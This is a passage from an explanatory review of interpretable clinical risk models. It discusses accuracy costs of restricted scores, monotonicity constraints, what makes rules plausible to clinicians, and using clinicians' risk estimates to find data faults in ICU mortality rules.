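Some questionable rules got through into their published checklist for death among heart-failure patients. One gives a point for a creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0, so a patient whose creatinine rises from 4.9 to 5.5 loses a point even though the kidneys are doing worse. Dialysis may explain the rule, as with the similar pattern in the Boston records. A clinician might well object if asked whether the direction of risk makes sense. Developers could also prevent the problem with a monotonicity constraint, which would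 stop the score from falling as creatinine rises.

Another problem comes from combining the rules. One rule gives a point for a white blood cell count from 10 to 20, another for a count of at least 10 with a bicarbonate of 25 or less, and a third for an emergency or urgent admission. On the checklist, three points mean a high risk of death, so an emergency patient with a barely raised white count of 12 and a normal bicarbonate of 24 meets the threshold. A reviewer can miss this because they see only one rule at a time, and each of the three can pass as reasonable.

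Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk. The clinicians preferred the AgentScore version in 81% of comparisons and thought it closer to the reasoning in guidelines in 85%. Some complained that FasterRisk's weights, such as +3 and +5, would require mental arithmetic. The accuracy test had not allowed such weights, so the clinicians judged a more complicated version of FasterRisk than the one tested for accuracy. They were also told to assume that both scores were equally accurate. The survey shows that they liked the format, but not that they would have approved each rule or given up any accuracy to use the checklists.

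Their trust depended far more on testing. They rated their trust in an AI-made score at 2.7 on average on a five-point scale, and at 4.4 if researchers had validated it on 50,000 patients elsewhere.

### What the restrictions cost

These are the measured costs, with each restricted model beside a less restricted one for the same task:

| Task and source | Restriction | Restricted model | Comparison model |
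|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock (Liu and colleagues) | 15 quick measurements, in a point score | AUROC 0.9458 | 0.9651, best model using all variables |
| Average of eight tasks (Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues) | At most six one-point rules | AUROC 0.71 | 0.73, decision tree |
| Acute kidney injury (same study) | Same | AUROC 0.79 | 0.85, decision tree |
| Death with heart failure (same study) | Same | AUROC 0.79 | 0.77, decision tree |
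| Long stay with chronic lung disease (same study) | Same | AUROC 0.63 | 0.69, decision tree |
| Antipsychotic prescription (Lage and Doshi-Velez) | A few concepts built from codes | 60.4% correct | 67.0%, random forest |
| Child-welfare risk (Zewe) | Only variables that met the team's definitions of interpretability | Loss "almost negligible" | Original model; no figure given |

AgentScore's average loss is 0.02, but its loss is 0.06 on two tasks. The average probably also understates the loss in accuracy, because the comparison model is itself a small decision tree, with at most four tests in a row, and a larger model might have done better.

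The septic-shock score's small loss of accuracy may be hard to repeat for other outcomes. The restriction probably kept blood pressure and lactate, which help define septic shock, because blood pressure is a vital sign and blood-gas machines commonly measure lactate.

It also matters what each restriction removed, because using fewer variables is different from using more meaningful ones. A model with three variables can include the number of calcium tests, while a model with 400 can consist entirely of diagnoses and laboratory values that any doctor would recognize. Liu and colleagues chose variables for their importance and speed rather than their meaning. AgentScore limits the number of rules, their weights and their content at once, so nobody can tell how much each limit reduces accuracy.

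Only the child-welfare example comes close to showing how much accuracy a model loses when it uses only meaningful variables. Its developers retrained the model using only variables they considered interpretable, but Zytek gave no number when describing the loss to Zewe. The model was also linear from the start, so it had little complexity to lose. A direct test would compare the best 15 variables of any kind with the best 15 meaningful ones, using the same type of model.

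### From AUROC to missed patients

The 0.0193 loss in AUROC could mean missing about 60% more of the patients who will develop septic shock. This estimate assumes that both models give bell-shaped scores with equal spread for patients who will and won't develop shock. The AUROCs then imply that the two groups' average scores are 2.56 standard deviations apart for the full model and 2.27 for the point score. If each model raises a false alarm for 10% of the patients who won't develop shock, the full model misses about 100 of every 1,000 patients who will, and the point score misses about 162.

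So the point score misses roughly 60% more patients, even though the AUROC fell by only 2%. This figure is approximate because real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, and it would change with the number of false alarms a hospital accepts. When Liu and colleagues sorted actual patients into four risk groups, 71 of the 766 who developed shock were in the two lowest. They had also used data from most of these 766 patients to train or tune the score, so it might miss more in a new hospital.

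The point score may save time, because a model that needs many laboratory results may have to wait for them. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each hour of delay in treating septic shock was associated with a 7.6% increase in mortality. The AUROCs don't account for this delay. Also in the score's favor, some of its "false alarms" were very sick patients. Patients in the highest risk group who were never diagnosed with septic shock survived less often than those who were. They more often had low blood pressure but received less fluid and fewer vasopressors. The definition of septic shock requires both adequate fluid and vasopressors, so some of these patients may have gone undiagnosed because they didn't receive both.

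### When a sensible model is among the most accurate

Developers may not have to give up any accuracy if many different models predict about equally well. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set. For a tolerance ε, the set contains every model whose error is at most ε above that of the best one. If clinicians find at least one model in the set sensible, developers can choose it and increase the error by at most ε.

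Medical records often produce large sets of this kind, partly because overlapping variables such as creatinine and blood urea nitrogen can replace each other. The records also omit much of what decides whether a patient lives, so even the best model makes many errors, and quite different models can do about as well.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) summarize her case in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Simple models can match neural networks on structured data with naturally meaningful variables, which are common in medicine, if the data are carefully prepared. People who understand a model can also find and fix faults in the data, such as the zero heart rates in the pneumonia data, which may make the next version more accurate. Rudin would allow black-box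 models in high-stakes decisions only if nobody can find an equally accurate interpretable one.

The argument is weaker for raw signals and images. A single pixel or point on a heart tracing has no clinical meaning, so developers have to construct meaningful variables first, and the model loses any information those variables leave out. Text has the same problem. When Lage and Doshi-Velez applied their method to restaurant reviews, the concepts predicted 75.6% of ratings correctly, compared with 93.5% for a random forest using individual words. More concepts might narrow the gap. Rudin and a co-author point to image models that lost little accuracy when built with interpretable parts.

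When an outcome is rare, a study can have too few cases to reveal a difference in accuracy between two models. If only 30 of 3,000 patients die, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. The standard error of the difference between two models is usually smaller when researchers test both on the same patients, but they could still easily miss a real loss of 0.02. A developer could then choose the more clinically sensible model and wrongly report that it is no less accurate.

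Even models that are equally accurate overall can give different predictions for the same patient. Preferring sensible models also has a drawback that AUROC doesn't measure. Zytek and colleagues warn that a model limited to variables people already find meaningful can't discover patterns that nobody expected. Having experts remove rules they disagree with carries a similar risk.

### Accuracy or understanding

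When a model built from clinical terms is less accurate than the alternative, choosing between them is an ethical question. The philosopher Alex John London makes the best-known case for accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), which compares opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilizes mood. But they had good evidence that the drugs helped, and London argues that patients care more about that than about the mechanism. He says a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so anyone who prefers it should show that its benefits outweigh that risk. He calls a general preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no such evidence.

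Hatherley and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy helps patients only if clinicians act on its predictions. People often reject advice from software even after seeing it perform well. Studies find this especially among experts, among people who have seen the software make a mistake, and when its workings seem opaque. Hatherley and colleagues argue that developers have to take doctors' reluctance into account even if it is a prejudice.

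The septic-shock example shows how large this effect would need to be to offset the point score's lower accuracy. The full model identifies 900 of every 1,000 patients who will develop shock, and the point score identifies 838. If staff act on 80% of the full model's correct warnings, 720 patients benefit. For the point score to benefit as many, staff would have to act on 86% of its correct warnings. An increase from 80% to 86% is plausible, but so is no increase, and staff who understand a score may also follow it when it is wrong.

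Hatherley and colleagues show that a less accurate model could serve patients better, but they don't present a case in which one did, so they don't meet London's demand for evidence. They also point out that, when they wrote, there was little evidence that even very accurate medical AI benefited patients, so accuracy can't be assumed to bring benefit either. Patients may be closer to London's view, since participants in a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues cite were less likely to value explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

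Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues against the comparison with drugs. A drug trial gives fairly good reason to expect the same effect in similar patients elsewhere, but a model's accuracy can drop when a hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. For example, some models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text printed on the images and the position of patients' shoulders. They scored well in tests despite having learned little about the disease. Someone who can see which variables a model uses is more likely to find such a fault before the model reaches another hospital. Grote accepts that transparency doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere, and that a model can work elsewhere without it.

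This answer to London is that an opaque model's measured accuracy is less certain than it looks, so a small advantage on test data may not hold in use. The argument doesn't depend on doctors' preferences. A hospital can reduce the uncertainty by testing the model on its own patients, which weakens the case for simplicity there.

Grote also doubts that very simple models are always feasible. He separates "strong" interpretability, which relies on simple models throughout, from a "moderate" version that builds understandable parts into a neural network. His main example of the latter is a network that examines mammograms by imitating how radiologists reason from earlier cases. He thinks the moderate version is more promising for clinical use. That seems right for scans, where simple models have no meaningful variables to start from. For vital signs and laboratory results, the septic-shock score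 suggests that a simple model can come close enough to a complex one in accuracy for a hospital to test both.

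## What makes a rule look plausible to a clinician

A model built from clinical terms can still contain rules that clinicians refuse to use. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) point out that people can fully understand a rule without believing it. Their example is a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. People also sometimes believe a rule for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true.

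### Direction

Clinicians dislike rules that count a bad result as a good sign. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, found many such rules when they trained a program to screen for early dementia. Their data held 315 people's answers to two short tests of memory and thinking, along with age, sex and education. Doctors normally add up the errors on such a test and compare the total with a cut-off. The program produced lists of rules instead, including this one:

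1. If the person has more than 5 years of education and knows neither the date nor the name of a nearby street, they are normal.
2. Otherwise, if they needed more than 2 repetitions to learn an address and are over 86, they are normal.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, they are normal.
4. Otherwise, they are impaired.

If a 75-year-old with eight years of education knows neither the date nor the street, the first rule labels them normal. But if the same person knew the date, none of the first three rules would apply, and the list would label them impaired.

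A monotonicity constraint forbids this. Let f(x) be the risk that a model gives a patient with values x, and let j be a variable whose higher values should mean more danger. The constraint is

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ⱼ > xⱼ and all other values are the same.

A worse result on one test can never lower the predicted risk. For a variable that doctors expect to be protective, such as education, a higher value can never raise it. Pazzani and colleagues enforced this constraint by limiting the conditions the program could use. To describe normal people, it could use "fewer than two mistakes" but not "more than two mistakes".

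They compared accuracy over 50 random divisions of the data. They also asked two neurologists to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each of 32 lists, half of them built with the constraints.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions pointing the wrong way | 2.13 | 0 |
| First neurologist's average rating | 3.25 | 5.56 |
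| Second neurologist's average rating | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The second neurologist's ratings are better evidence because the first had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, while the second had no connection with it. The second also preferred the constrained lists, but gave them an average of only 2.38 out of 10. One of these lists labels everyone with more than 17 years of education normal, even someone who fails every question. It is a bad rule even though all its conditions point in the expected direction.

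The constraints did not reduce accuracy because the conditions that contradicted the expected directions added little. Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a program picks such conditions. After the first conditions in a rule, few patients remain, and a useless condition can look informative by chance. Several conditions may also be almost equally informative, and the program takes whichever scores best. When the researchers deliberately reversed all the expected directions, accuracy fell only to 88.1%, so it was a poor guide to whether a list made medical sense.

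*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), by the same team, added a second task, assessing the risk of developmental disability. Again, the constrained rules were at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

The result also holds for a modern model. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 American prostate cancer patients to predict survival ten years after treatment. In both a neural network and an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, predicted survival did not fall steadily as the cancer stage rose. The two models also produced different curves from the same training data. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which variables should always move the prediction in the same direction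 and built the answers into the XGBoost model, with no loss of performance.

Wrong-way effects are harder to see in such a model than in a written list, because an explanation of one patient's prediction shows only one point on each curve. Vallon and colleagues showed clinicians how the constrained and unconstrained models reached their predictions for individual patients. The clinicians saw the difference more clearly when the two models diverged more in how they treated a patient. A clinician who reviews patients one at a time could therefore miss a wrong-way effect that is small in most of them.

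Constraints suit only variables that are dangerous in one direction. Both very low and very high calcium are dangerous, so a developer would have to leave calcium unconstrained or split it into two variables, one for low values and one for high. Constraints also can't reveal a danger that doesn't show up in the data. If the pneumonia model had been constrained so that asthma couldn't lower the predicted risk, asthma would probably have had no effect on the prediction instead of raising it.

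### Agreement with what clinicians expect

Clinicians also judge an explanation by whether it names the variables they would have named. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany, and showed all 15 the same patient. A model using seven blood measurements had predicted that the patient was likely to suffer decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. The prediction came with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of changes that would lower the predicted risk, and a short rule with conditions on two of the measurements.

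Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first. Ten said it agreed with their clinical reasoning, compared with eight for the table and four for the rule. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a substance that a strained heart releases into the blood, to matter most, and the chart put it at the top. In an earlier study in Pittsburgh, Barda and colleagues found that counterintuitive risk factors made a prediction less credible.

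Agreement with clinicians' expectations is weak evidence that a model is right, because faulty models usually get the best-known variables right too. Their faults tend to lie in a less important variable, a cut-off or the handling of missing values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidate models are sound, and that the expected variable comes first in 90% of sound models and 70% of faulty ones. Seeing the expected variable in first place then raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to only 56%, while seeing an unexpected one lowers it to 25%. An unexpected result therefore deserves more attention than an expected one.

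Agreement was especially likely in the German study. Two experienced cardiologists had already checked the patient case and the explanations for clinical plausibility, so the interviewees saw only material that had passed. The model was also trained on doctors' judgments, since the researchers identified decompensation from medical records and treatment with furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. Doctors use NT-proBNP to diagnose heart failure, so a model trained on their diagnoses will probably rank it highly.

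Eleven of the 15 said the SHAP chart would help them judge when to trust the predictions. But Haas and colleagues consider the model unfit for clinical use because they built it from only 173 observations with many missing values and never tested it at another hospital. A cardiologist could not see these problems in the chart, which shows seven familiar measurements.

### Rules that seem too simple

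A rule can also match what clinicians already know so closely that it seems to add little. The two-variable rule in the German interviews used measurements that cardiologists consider important, yet ten of the 15 participants ranked it last, and ten complained that it was too simple or added little. The internist said, "I already knew that." The rule covered every predicted risk from 67% to 100%, so it couldn't help a doctor decide which high-risk patient to see first.

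The four physicians in Jung and colleagues' study of a planned system for recommending ventilator settings rejected rules altogether. They saw mock-ups of several kinds of explanation, including an "if-then" sentence and a small decision tree that approximated how the system had reached its recommendation. Three found the rules understandable and appealing, and the fourth gave no answer, but all four considered them unsuitable for clinical work and wanted them removed.

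The physicians gave three reasons against showing the rules. The rules would make the system look simpler than it is, inexperienced staff might unknowingly learn unvalidated rules from the display, and a warning that the rules were only approximations would take up further resources. Three of the physicians wrote about a false sense of security. Jung and colleagues then dropped the rules from the session with nurses, so nobody knows whether the nurses would have agreed.

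The four physicians were a narrow sample, since they all came from one research group and had helped develop the system. The mock-ups also had no working model behind them, so the physicians were rejecting a format rather than any particular rule.

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from several fields and showed them a made-up example with three kinds of explanation. Most preferred a bar chart of each variable's importance because they could take it in at a glance. But one found the chart almost "not believable" for a complex decision and said that seeing the decision mechanism in rules made a prediction more "believable". Interviewees also thought that rules resembled the way doctors decide and gave them something concrete to rely on. Two of ten warned that a long set of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot.

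The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used rules differently. In the Dutch example, the rules were the model, so a reader could trace the whole prediction through them. In the ventilation study, the rules only approximated a more complicated system, and the physicians mainly complained about how faithfully they did so. That complaint wouldn't apply to a point score or rule list that a hospital uses to make the predictions themselves.

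But bar charts also simplify, and the ventilation physicians accepted them. Perhaps a rule looks more like an instruction. A trainee can learn what to do from "if oxygen is below this level, raise the pressure", but not from a bar showing that oxygen level mattered. Röber and colleagues worry about the charts too, warning that a simple explanation that matches a doctor's expectations can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already thinks.

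### Length and familiar words

Programs that learn rules usually favor short ones, partly because long rules often fit chance patterns in the data. Developers also tend to assume that people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this assumption by collecting nearly 3,000 judgments of rules in four subject areas from 390 people recruited online. They found no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four areas people somewhat preferred longer ones.

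Longer rules may seem more plausible partly because of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. "Septic shock, kidney failure and low calcium" describes a dying patient more fully than "septic shock", so it can seem more convincing. But adding a condition never increases the number of patients who meet a rule, and people tend to overlook how small the sample has become. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients who meet a one-condition rule die, as do 8 of the 20 who meet a longer rule. The risk appears higher under the longer rule, at 40% instead of 30%, but the standard error of the 40% estimate is about 11 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

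Adding a condition can make a rule less plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues also discuss the weak evidence effect, in which adding a weak reason for a claim makes people believe it less. A doctor might trust a rule less if it ended with "and was admitted on a Tuesday", even if the other conditions were sound.

The limited evidence from clinicians suggests that length matters less than content. The number of wrong-way conditions in a dementia list correlated at 0.43 with the first neurologist's willingness to follow it and at 0.62 with the second's. The total number of conditions correlated at only 0.21 and 0.02. But these lists were all fairly short, so they can't show how doctors would react to a rule with 15 conditions.

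Familiar wording may make a rule seem more plausible through the recognition heuristic, the tendency to give more weight to things one recognizes. A rule about "lactate" may persuade a doctor more readily than an equally accurate one about an obscure ratio. A rule may also seem more plausible when its conditions seem to belong together. Both effects would favor clinical terms over variables chosen for accuracy, regardless of which predicted better. But applying these general habits of thought to doctors reading medical rules is an inference. A direct test would show clinicians the same rule in two wordings, such as "five calcium tests ordered" and "closely monitored calcium", and compare their ratings.

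### Reasons that people invent

People who see a puzzling predictor often make up a reason for it. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if they were important to a model's prediction. Participants came up with explanations for why those words mattered.

Qu and colleagues studied predictors that were real but looked wrong. Their study was about online shopping, not medicine, and the 300 participants were members of the public. The models classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative by the words they contained, and some words pointed in an unexpected direction. "Problems" predicted a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems", and "fit" predicted a negative one because people mostly mention fit when a product doesn't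 fit.

Participants without any help guessed the direction of such words correctly half the time, no better than chance. Others saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, examples of those reviews, common phrases containing the word, or a combination of these. The pie chart alone made people's answers more accurate but did not significantly increase their trust in the system or their sense of understanding it. The chart together with either examples or phrases increased all three.

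If clinicians react similarly, they would accept that patients with five calcium tests die more often without understanding why. A display could add typical reasons doctors ordered the tests. That might make the variable more believable and would show doctors that the test count is a proxy.

The study can't show whether such displays help people reject bad predictors. Qu and colleagues chose only words that improved the model's accuracy, so accepting them was always correct. Examples and phrases might also make a spurious predictor more convincing. Doctors could be more vulnerable to this than shoppers, since they know many mechanisms and can probably find one to fit almost any rule.

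Developers may be able to predict which variables will puzzle people. Qu and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative, and its answers correlated at 0.91 with participants' judgments. A similar check could pick out medical variables that need an explanation, but developers would first have to test it against clinicians' intuitions, which differ from the public's.

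### Specialty and experience

The same rule can appeal to one group of clinicians and not to another. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked five emergency doctors and five infectious-disease specialists in Pavia, Italy, to review predictions of whether Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each prediction came with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a diagram of a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities. The infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable in 72% of cases. The emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor, thinking aloud during the task, said the trees resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors keep in their heads.

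Doctors with at least ten years of experience were almost evenly divided, choosing SHAP in 48% of cases and the tree in 44%. On average, the ten clinicians agreed with 86% of predictions, although the researchers had deliberately made half of the predictions wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience.

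This may be less bad than it looks. "Wrong" meant that the prediction differed from doctors' actual decisions during the pandemic, some of which may have been debatable. The clinicians also saw all the cases with correct predictions before those with wrong ones, which may have increased their trust. Bergomi and colleagues didn't ask the clinicians for a judgment before showing them the explanations, so they can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

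Clinicians also disagree about who should see simple rules. Some of the German interviewees thought the two-variable rule would suit general practitioners or doctors working outside their own field, who need to know quickly what to look at. The ventilation physicians worried most about people with little expertise using rules, because they would be least able to notice a wrong one.

Knowing a clinician's specialty may not be enough to choose an explanation. Two of the German participants ranked the unpopular two-variable rule first. In Pavia, a pair of clinicians with similar experience, one from each specialty, rated the explanations for each case. No pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or useful the explanations were.

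## Testing surprising rules against clinicians' estimates

Clinicians who see a rule's measured risk before giving an opinion may adjust their opinion to match, as the doctors in Pavia may have done with predictions. A more informative test is to hide the measured risk, ask clinicians to estimate it, and compare their estimates with the records. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues based the method in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* on this comparison. They used the disagreements to look for faults in the data, then trained a model that relied less on the disputed rules.

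### How the method works

The team took 24,508 intensive-care cases dating from 2001 to 2008 from MIMIC, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. The task was to predict death in hospital from 17 variables that common severity scores use, such as age, blood pressure, coma score and blood urea nitrogen (BUN). The researchers used the worst value of each measurement from the first 24 hours.

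They trained the model on 70% of the cases with RuleFit, a method that turns decision trees into a weighted list of rules:

1. Gradient boosting builds many small trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.
2. Software turns the paths through these trees into rules, about 2,000 in this study. One might be "age over 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". Each patient gets a 1 for every rule they meet and a 0 for every rule they don't.
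3. A sparse regression gives each rule a weight and drops most of the rules.

The regression minimizes

prediction error + λ × (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_K|)

where c₁ to c_K are the weights of the K rules and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rules that barely improve the predictions aren't worth their penalty, so they end up with a weight of exactly zero. In this study 126 rules survived, most of them with three to five variables. On the remaining 30% of cases, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy among patients who died and among those who survived) was 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest.

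Fifteen hospital and intensive-care clinicians in San Francisco then judged the 126 rules on a website. For each rule, the website showed the median and range of every variable, both for the patients who met the rule and for all patients. The clinicians rated how meeting the rule would change a patient's risk of death, on a five-point scale from 1 ("highly decrease") to 5 ("highly increase"). They did not see the measured risk. They took 41 minutes on average to rate all the rules, or about 20 seconds per rule, which is far less work than reviewing thousands of individual patients.

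Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk twice, once by the share of patients who died and once by the clinicians' average answer. The difference in rank is

ΔRank = rank by measured risk − rank by clinicians' estimates

Here is the calculation for three invented rules, in a hospital where 12% of all patients die:

| Patients who meet the rule | Measured risk | Rank | Clinicians' average | Rank | ΔRank |
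|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80, alert, healthy kidneys | 6% | 1 | 3.8 | 3 | −2 |
| Fever and fast heart rate | 15% | 2 | 2.9 | 1 | +1 |
| Alert, high BUN and high bilirubin | 24% | 3 | 3.4 | 2 | +1 |

A negative ΔRank means clinicians ranked the danger too high compared with the records, and a positive one means they ranked it too low. In this small example, both +1 values are side effects of the −2. If the clinicians had put the older patients at the bottom, all three differences would be zero. With 126 rules, this side effect hardly matters, because one misplaced rule can shift each of the others by only one place.

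A more serious weakness is that ranks ignore the size of the gaps between risks. If 30 rules all have measured risks between 11% and 13%, a rule can move almost 30 places because of a difference too small to matter to doctors. ΔRank also doesn't directly measure how the model uses a rule. A patient can meet several rules at once, and the model adds up their weights, so a rule that describes a high-risk group may still have a small weight if other rules already account for the risk.

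### Why clinicians and the records disagreed

Clinicians and the records mostly agreed. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by the clinicians' estimates, measured mortality rose from each group to the next. They then examined the 12 rules with the largest disagreements, six in each direction. These four show the main causes:

| Patients who meet the rule | ΔRank | Probable cause |
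|---|---|---|
| Coma score of 8 or less, fast heart rate, BUN not raised | −43 | Error in the coma scores |
| High oxygen ratio, fast heart rate, BUN not raised | +39 | Hidden confounder |
| About 75 or older, alert, good kidney function | −48 | Clinicians overrated age, at least in part |
| Coma score of 9 or more, raised BUN and bilirubin | +37 | Clinicians underrated the blood tests |

The Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 3, for a patient who doesn't respond at all, to 15. Clinicians thought that patients with scores of 8 or less were in great danger. But the database gave the lowest possible score to patients with breathing tubes, because they can't speak and staff can't complete the assessment. The team that maintains the database confirmed this.

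The dataset had no variable for intubation, so Gennatas and colleagues reconstructed it from a later release. Mortality was 28% among the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 without being intubated and 19% among the 6,493 intubated patients. If all the intubated patients had the lowest score, they made up 84% of the low-scoring group and lowered its mortality to about 20%. The clinicians' estimates suited patients who were really in a coma, but most of the patients with that score had it because they were intubated.

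Hospitals and researchers still handle these scores in different ways. According to *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission*, MIMIC patients who can't be assessed because of sedation or ventilation typically get a normal score of 15 if their brains are otherwise healthy. Elsewhere, sedated patients can get anything from 3 to 15, depending on who does the scoring. *Early pharmacologic venous thromboembolism prophylaxis and in-hospital mortality in ICU patients* used a newer release of the database, in which intubated patients get the minimum of 1 point for speech. An intubated patient who opens their eyes and follows commands could therefore have a score of 3, 11 or 15. A model trained on data that follows one of these conventions could make badly wrong predictions for patients at a hospital that uses another.

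The oxygen ratio was also a misleading input to the model, though less obviously. It is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a high ratio means the lungs are working well. Nobody had measured it in 54% of cases, and the dataset used the average, 332.6, for each missing value. Doctors tend to skip the test when a patient seems to be breathing well, and 94% of the patients without a measurement had no breathing tube.

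Two of the disputed rules required ratios above 342.3 and 336.7, just over the filled-in value, so they excluded everyone whose ratio was missing. About 60% of the remaining patients had a breathing tube. Among patients with a ratio above 336.7, about 10% died overall, including 13% of those with a tube and 4.6% of those without. The clinicians had expected a low risk, which fits the death rate among patients without a tube.

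Intubation was a hidden confounder here, a factor that was missing from the data but linked to both the variable and the outcome. Gennatas and colleagues could still use the other variables to predict who was intubated with 97% accuracy.

The oxygen ratio was the most important variable both for a random forest that predicted death and for one that predicted the clinicians' answers. The doctors used the ratio as a measure of lung function, but the model that predicted death used it largely as a proxy for intubation. Someone who compared only the two importance rankings would have wrongly concluded that the doctors and the model used the ratio in the same way.

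Solving the puzzle took more than the clinicians' answers. Gennatas and colleagues also credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who had already noticed how the filled-in averages affected models trained on this database. Chen, Tan and colleagues later published an account of this in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), which plots predicted risk against the oxygen ratio. In their version of the data, 60% of the ratios were missing and the average was 323.6. Predicted risk dropped sharply at that value and was higher on either side.

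The drop hardly affects accuracy, because most patients with that value really are at low risk. But a patient with a measured ratio of 323 has impaired lungs and would get the same low prediction. An expert can't fix this by redrawing the curve, as they could for asthma in the pneumonia model, because the model gives the same value to healthy patients without a measurement and sicker patients with one. A monotonicity constraint wouldn't separate them either.

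Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1. The model would still use the doctor's decision not to test, but people could see that it did. Two more advanced methods, which estimated each missing ratio from the patient's other data, were no safer. They produced estimates that were too low for patients whom doctors had presumed healthy, so the predicted risk became too low over a much wider range.

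The evidence that clinicians overrated the danger of being over 80 is weaker than it looks. It comes from two rules that included patients from about age 74, and 80.9 and 81.2 were only the median ages. The median oxygen ratio in both was 332.6, the same value used to fill in missing measurements, so many of these patients probably never had the ratio measured. Their low mortality may be partly because they had no breathing tube.

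The case that clinicians underrated BUN and bilirubin is stronger. Four of the disputed rules involved high values of one or both, and earlier studies had linked each measure to mortality. Most patients covered by these rules had good coma scores, which may have reassured the clinicians too much.

### Removing the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues next tested whether a model would predict better without the rules that clinicians disputed. They divided the rules into five groups by the absolute value of ΔRank and removed the groups one at a time, starting with the largest disagreements. They tested each model on three sets of patients: those held back from the original data, the original patients after the database team rebuilt many of the variables, and new patients from 2008 to 2012.

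On the held-back patients, every removal of rules lowered the AUROC. RuleFit had selected the rules for how well they predicted in the same kind of data, with the same faults. On the rebuilt data and the later patients, removing the most disputed rules raised the AUROC, but it fell again when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement were left.

The filtered model also needed fewer patients for training. With the two groups of rules that clinicians disputed least, performance on the rebuilt data levelled off at about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set. This reduction applies only to the last step, in which software sets the weights. The rules came from about 17,000 patients. The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on the rebuilt data, so it seems to depend on a change in the data between training and use.

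A gentler version keeps every rule but penalizes the disputed ones more heavily. It minimizes

prediction error + λ × Σ [1 + γ × |ΔRankₖ| / (sₖ + 4s_max)] × cₖ²

Here sₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers about rule k, s_max is the largest sₖ for any rule, and γ sets how much the clinicians' opinion counts. If γ and s_max are both 1, a rule with a ΔRank of 45 and an sₖ of 0.5 has 1 + 45/4.5 = 11 times the penalty of a rule with a ΔRank of 0. If the clinicians had disagreed more among themselves, with an sₖ of 1, the factor would be 10. This version gave similar results.

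Removing the rules that clinicians most disputed helped when the records changed, which is a reason to consider their estimates but not to follow them on every rule. The filter uses only the size of the disagreement, so it removes the BUN and bilirubin rules, where the clinicians were probably wrong, along with the coma-score rule, where their surprise exposed an error. The drop in performance at 53 rules is consistent with the filter removing good rules, but a model with fewer than half its rules might do worse whichever ones it lost. Removing the same number of rules at random would help to separate these explanations.

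Clinicians can also miss patterns when they have no data to start from. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) used symptom diaries that 214 patients kept on their phones to predict unplanned medical visits. An expert first wrote seven warning conditions, such as burning during urination, or weight gain with shortness of breath, but these conditions caught none of the 54 visits.

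Rules learned from the diaries did better but still performed poorly. In test patients they caught 6 of the 32 diary days that called for a warning and raised 122 false alarms. If a missed warning counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, never raising an alarm would have been slightly better. Two oncologists reviewed seven learned rules and found six reasonable. They suggested changes, such as requiring nausea, fatigue or pain as well as reduced wellbeing. Trojan and colleagues could test only one added condition, which made the alarms more precise but caused more missed warnings. It was easier for the oncologists to improve an existing rule than for the expert to write one from scratch.

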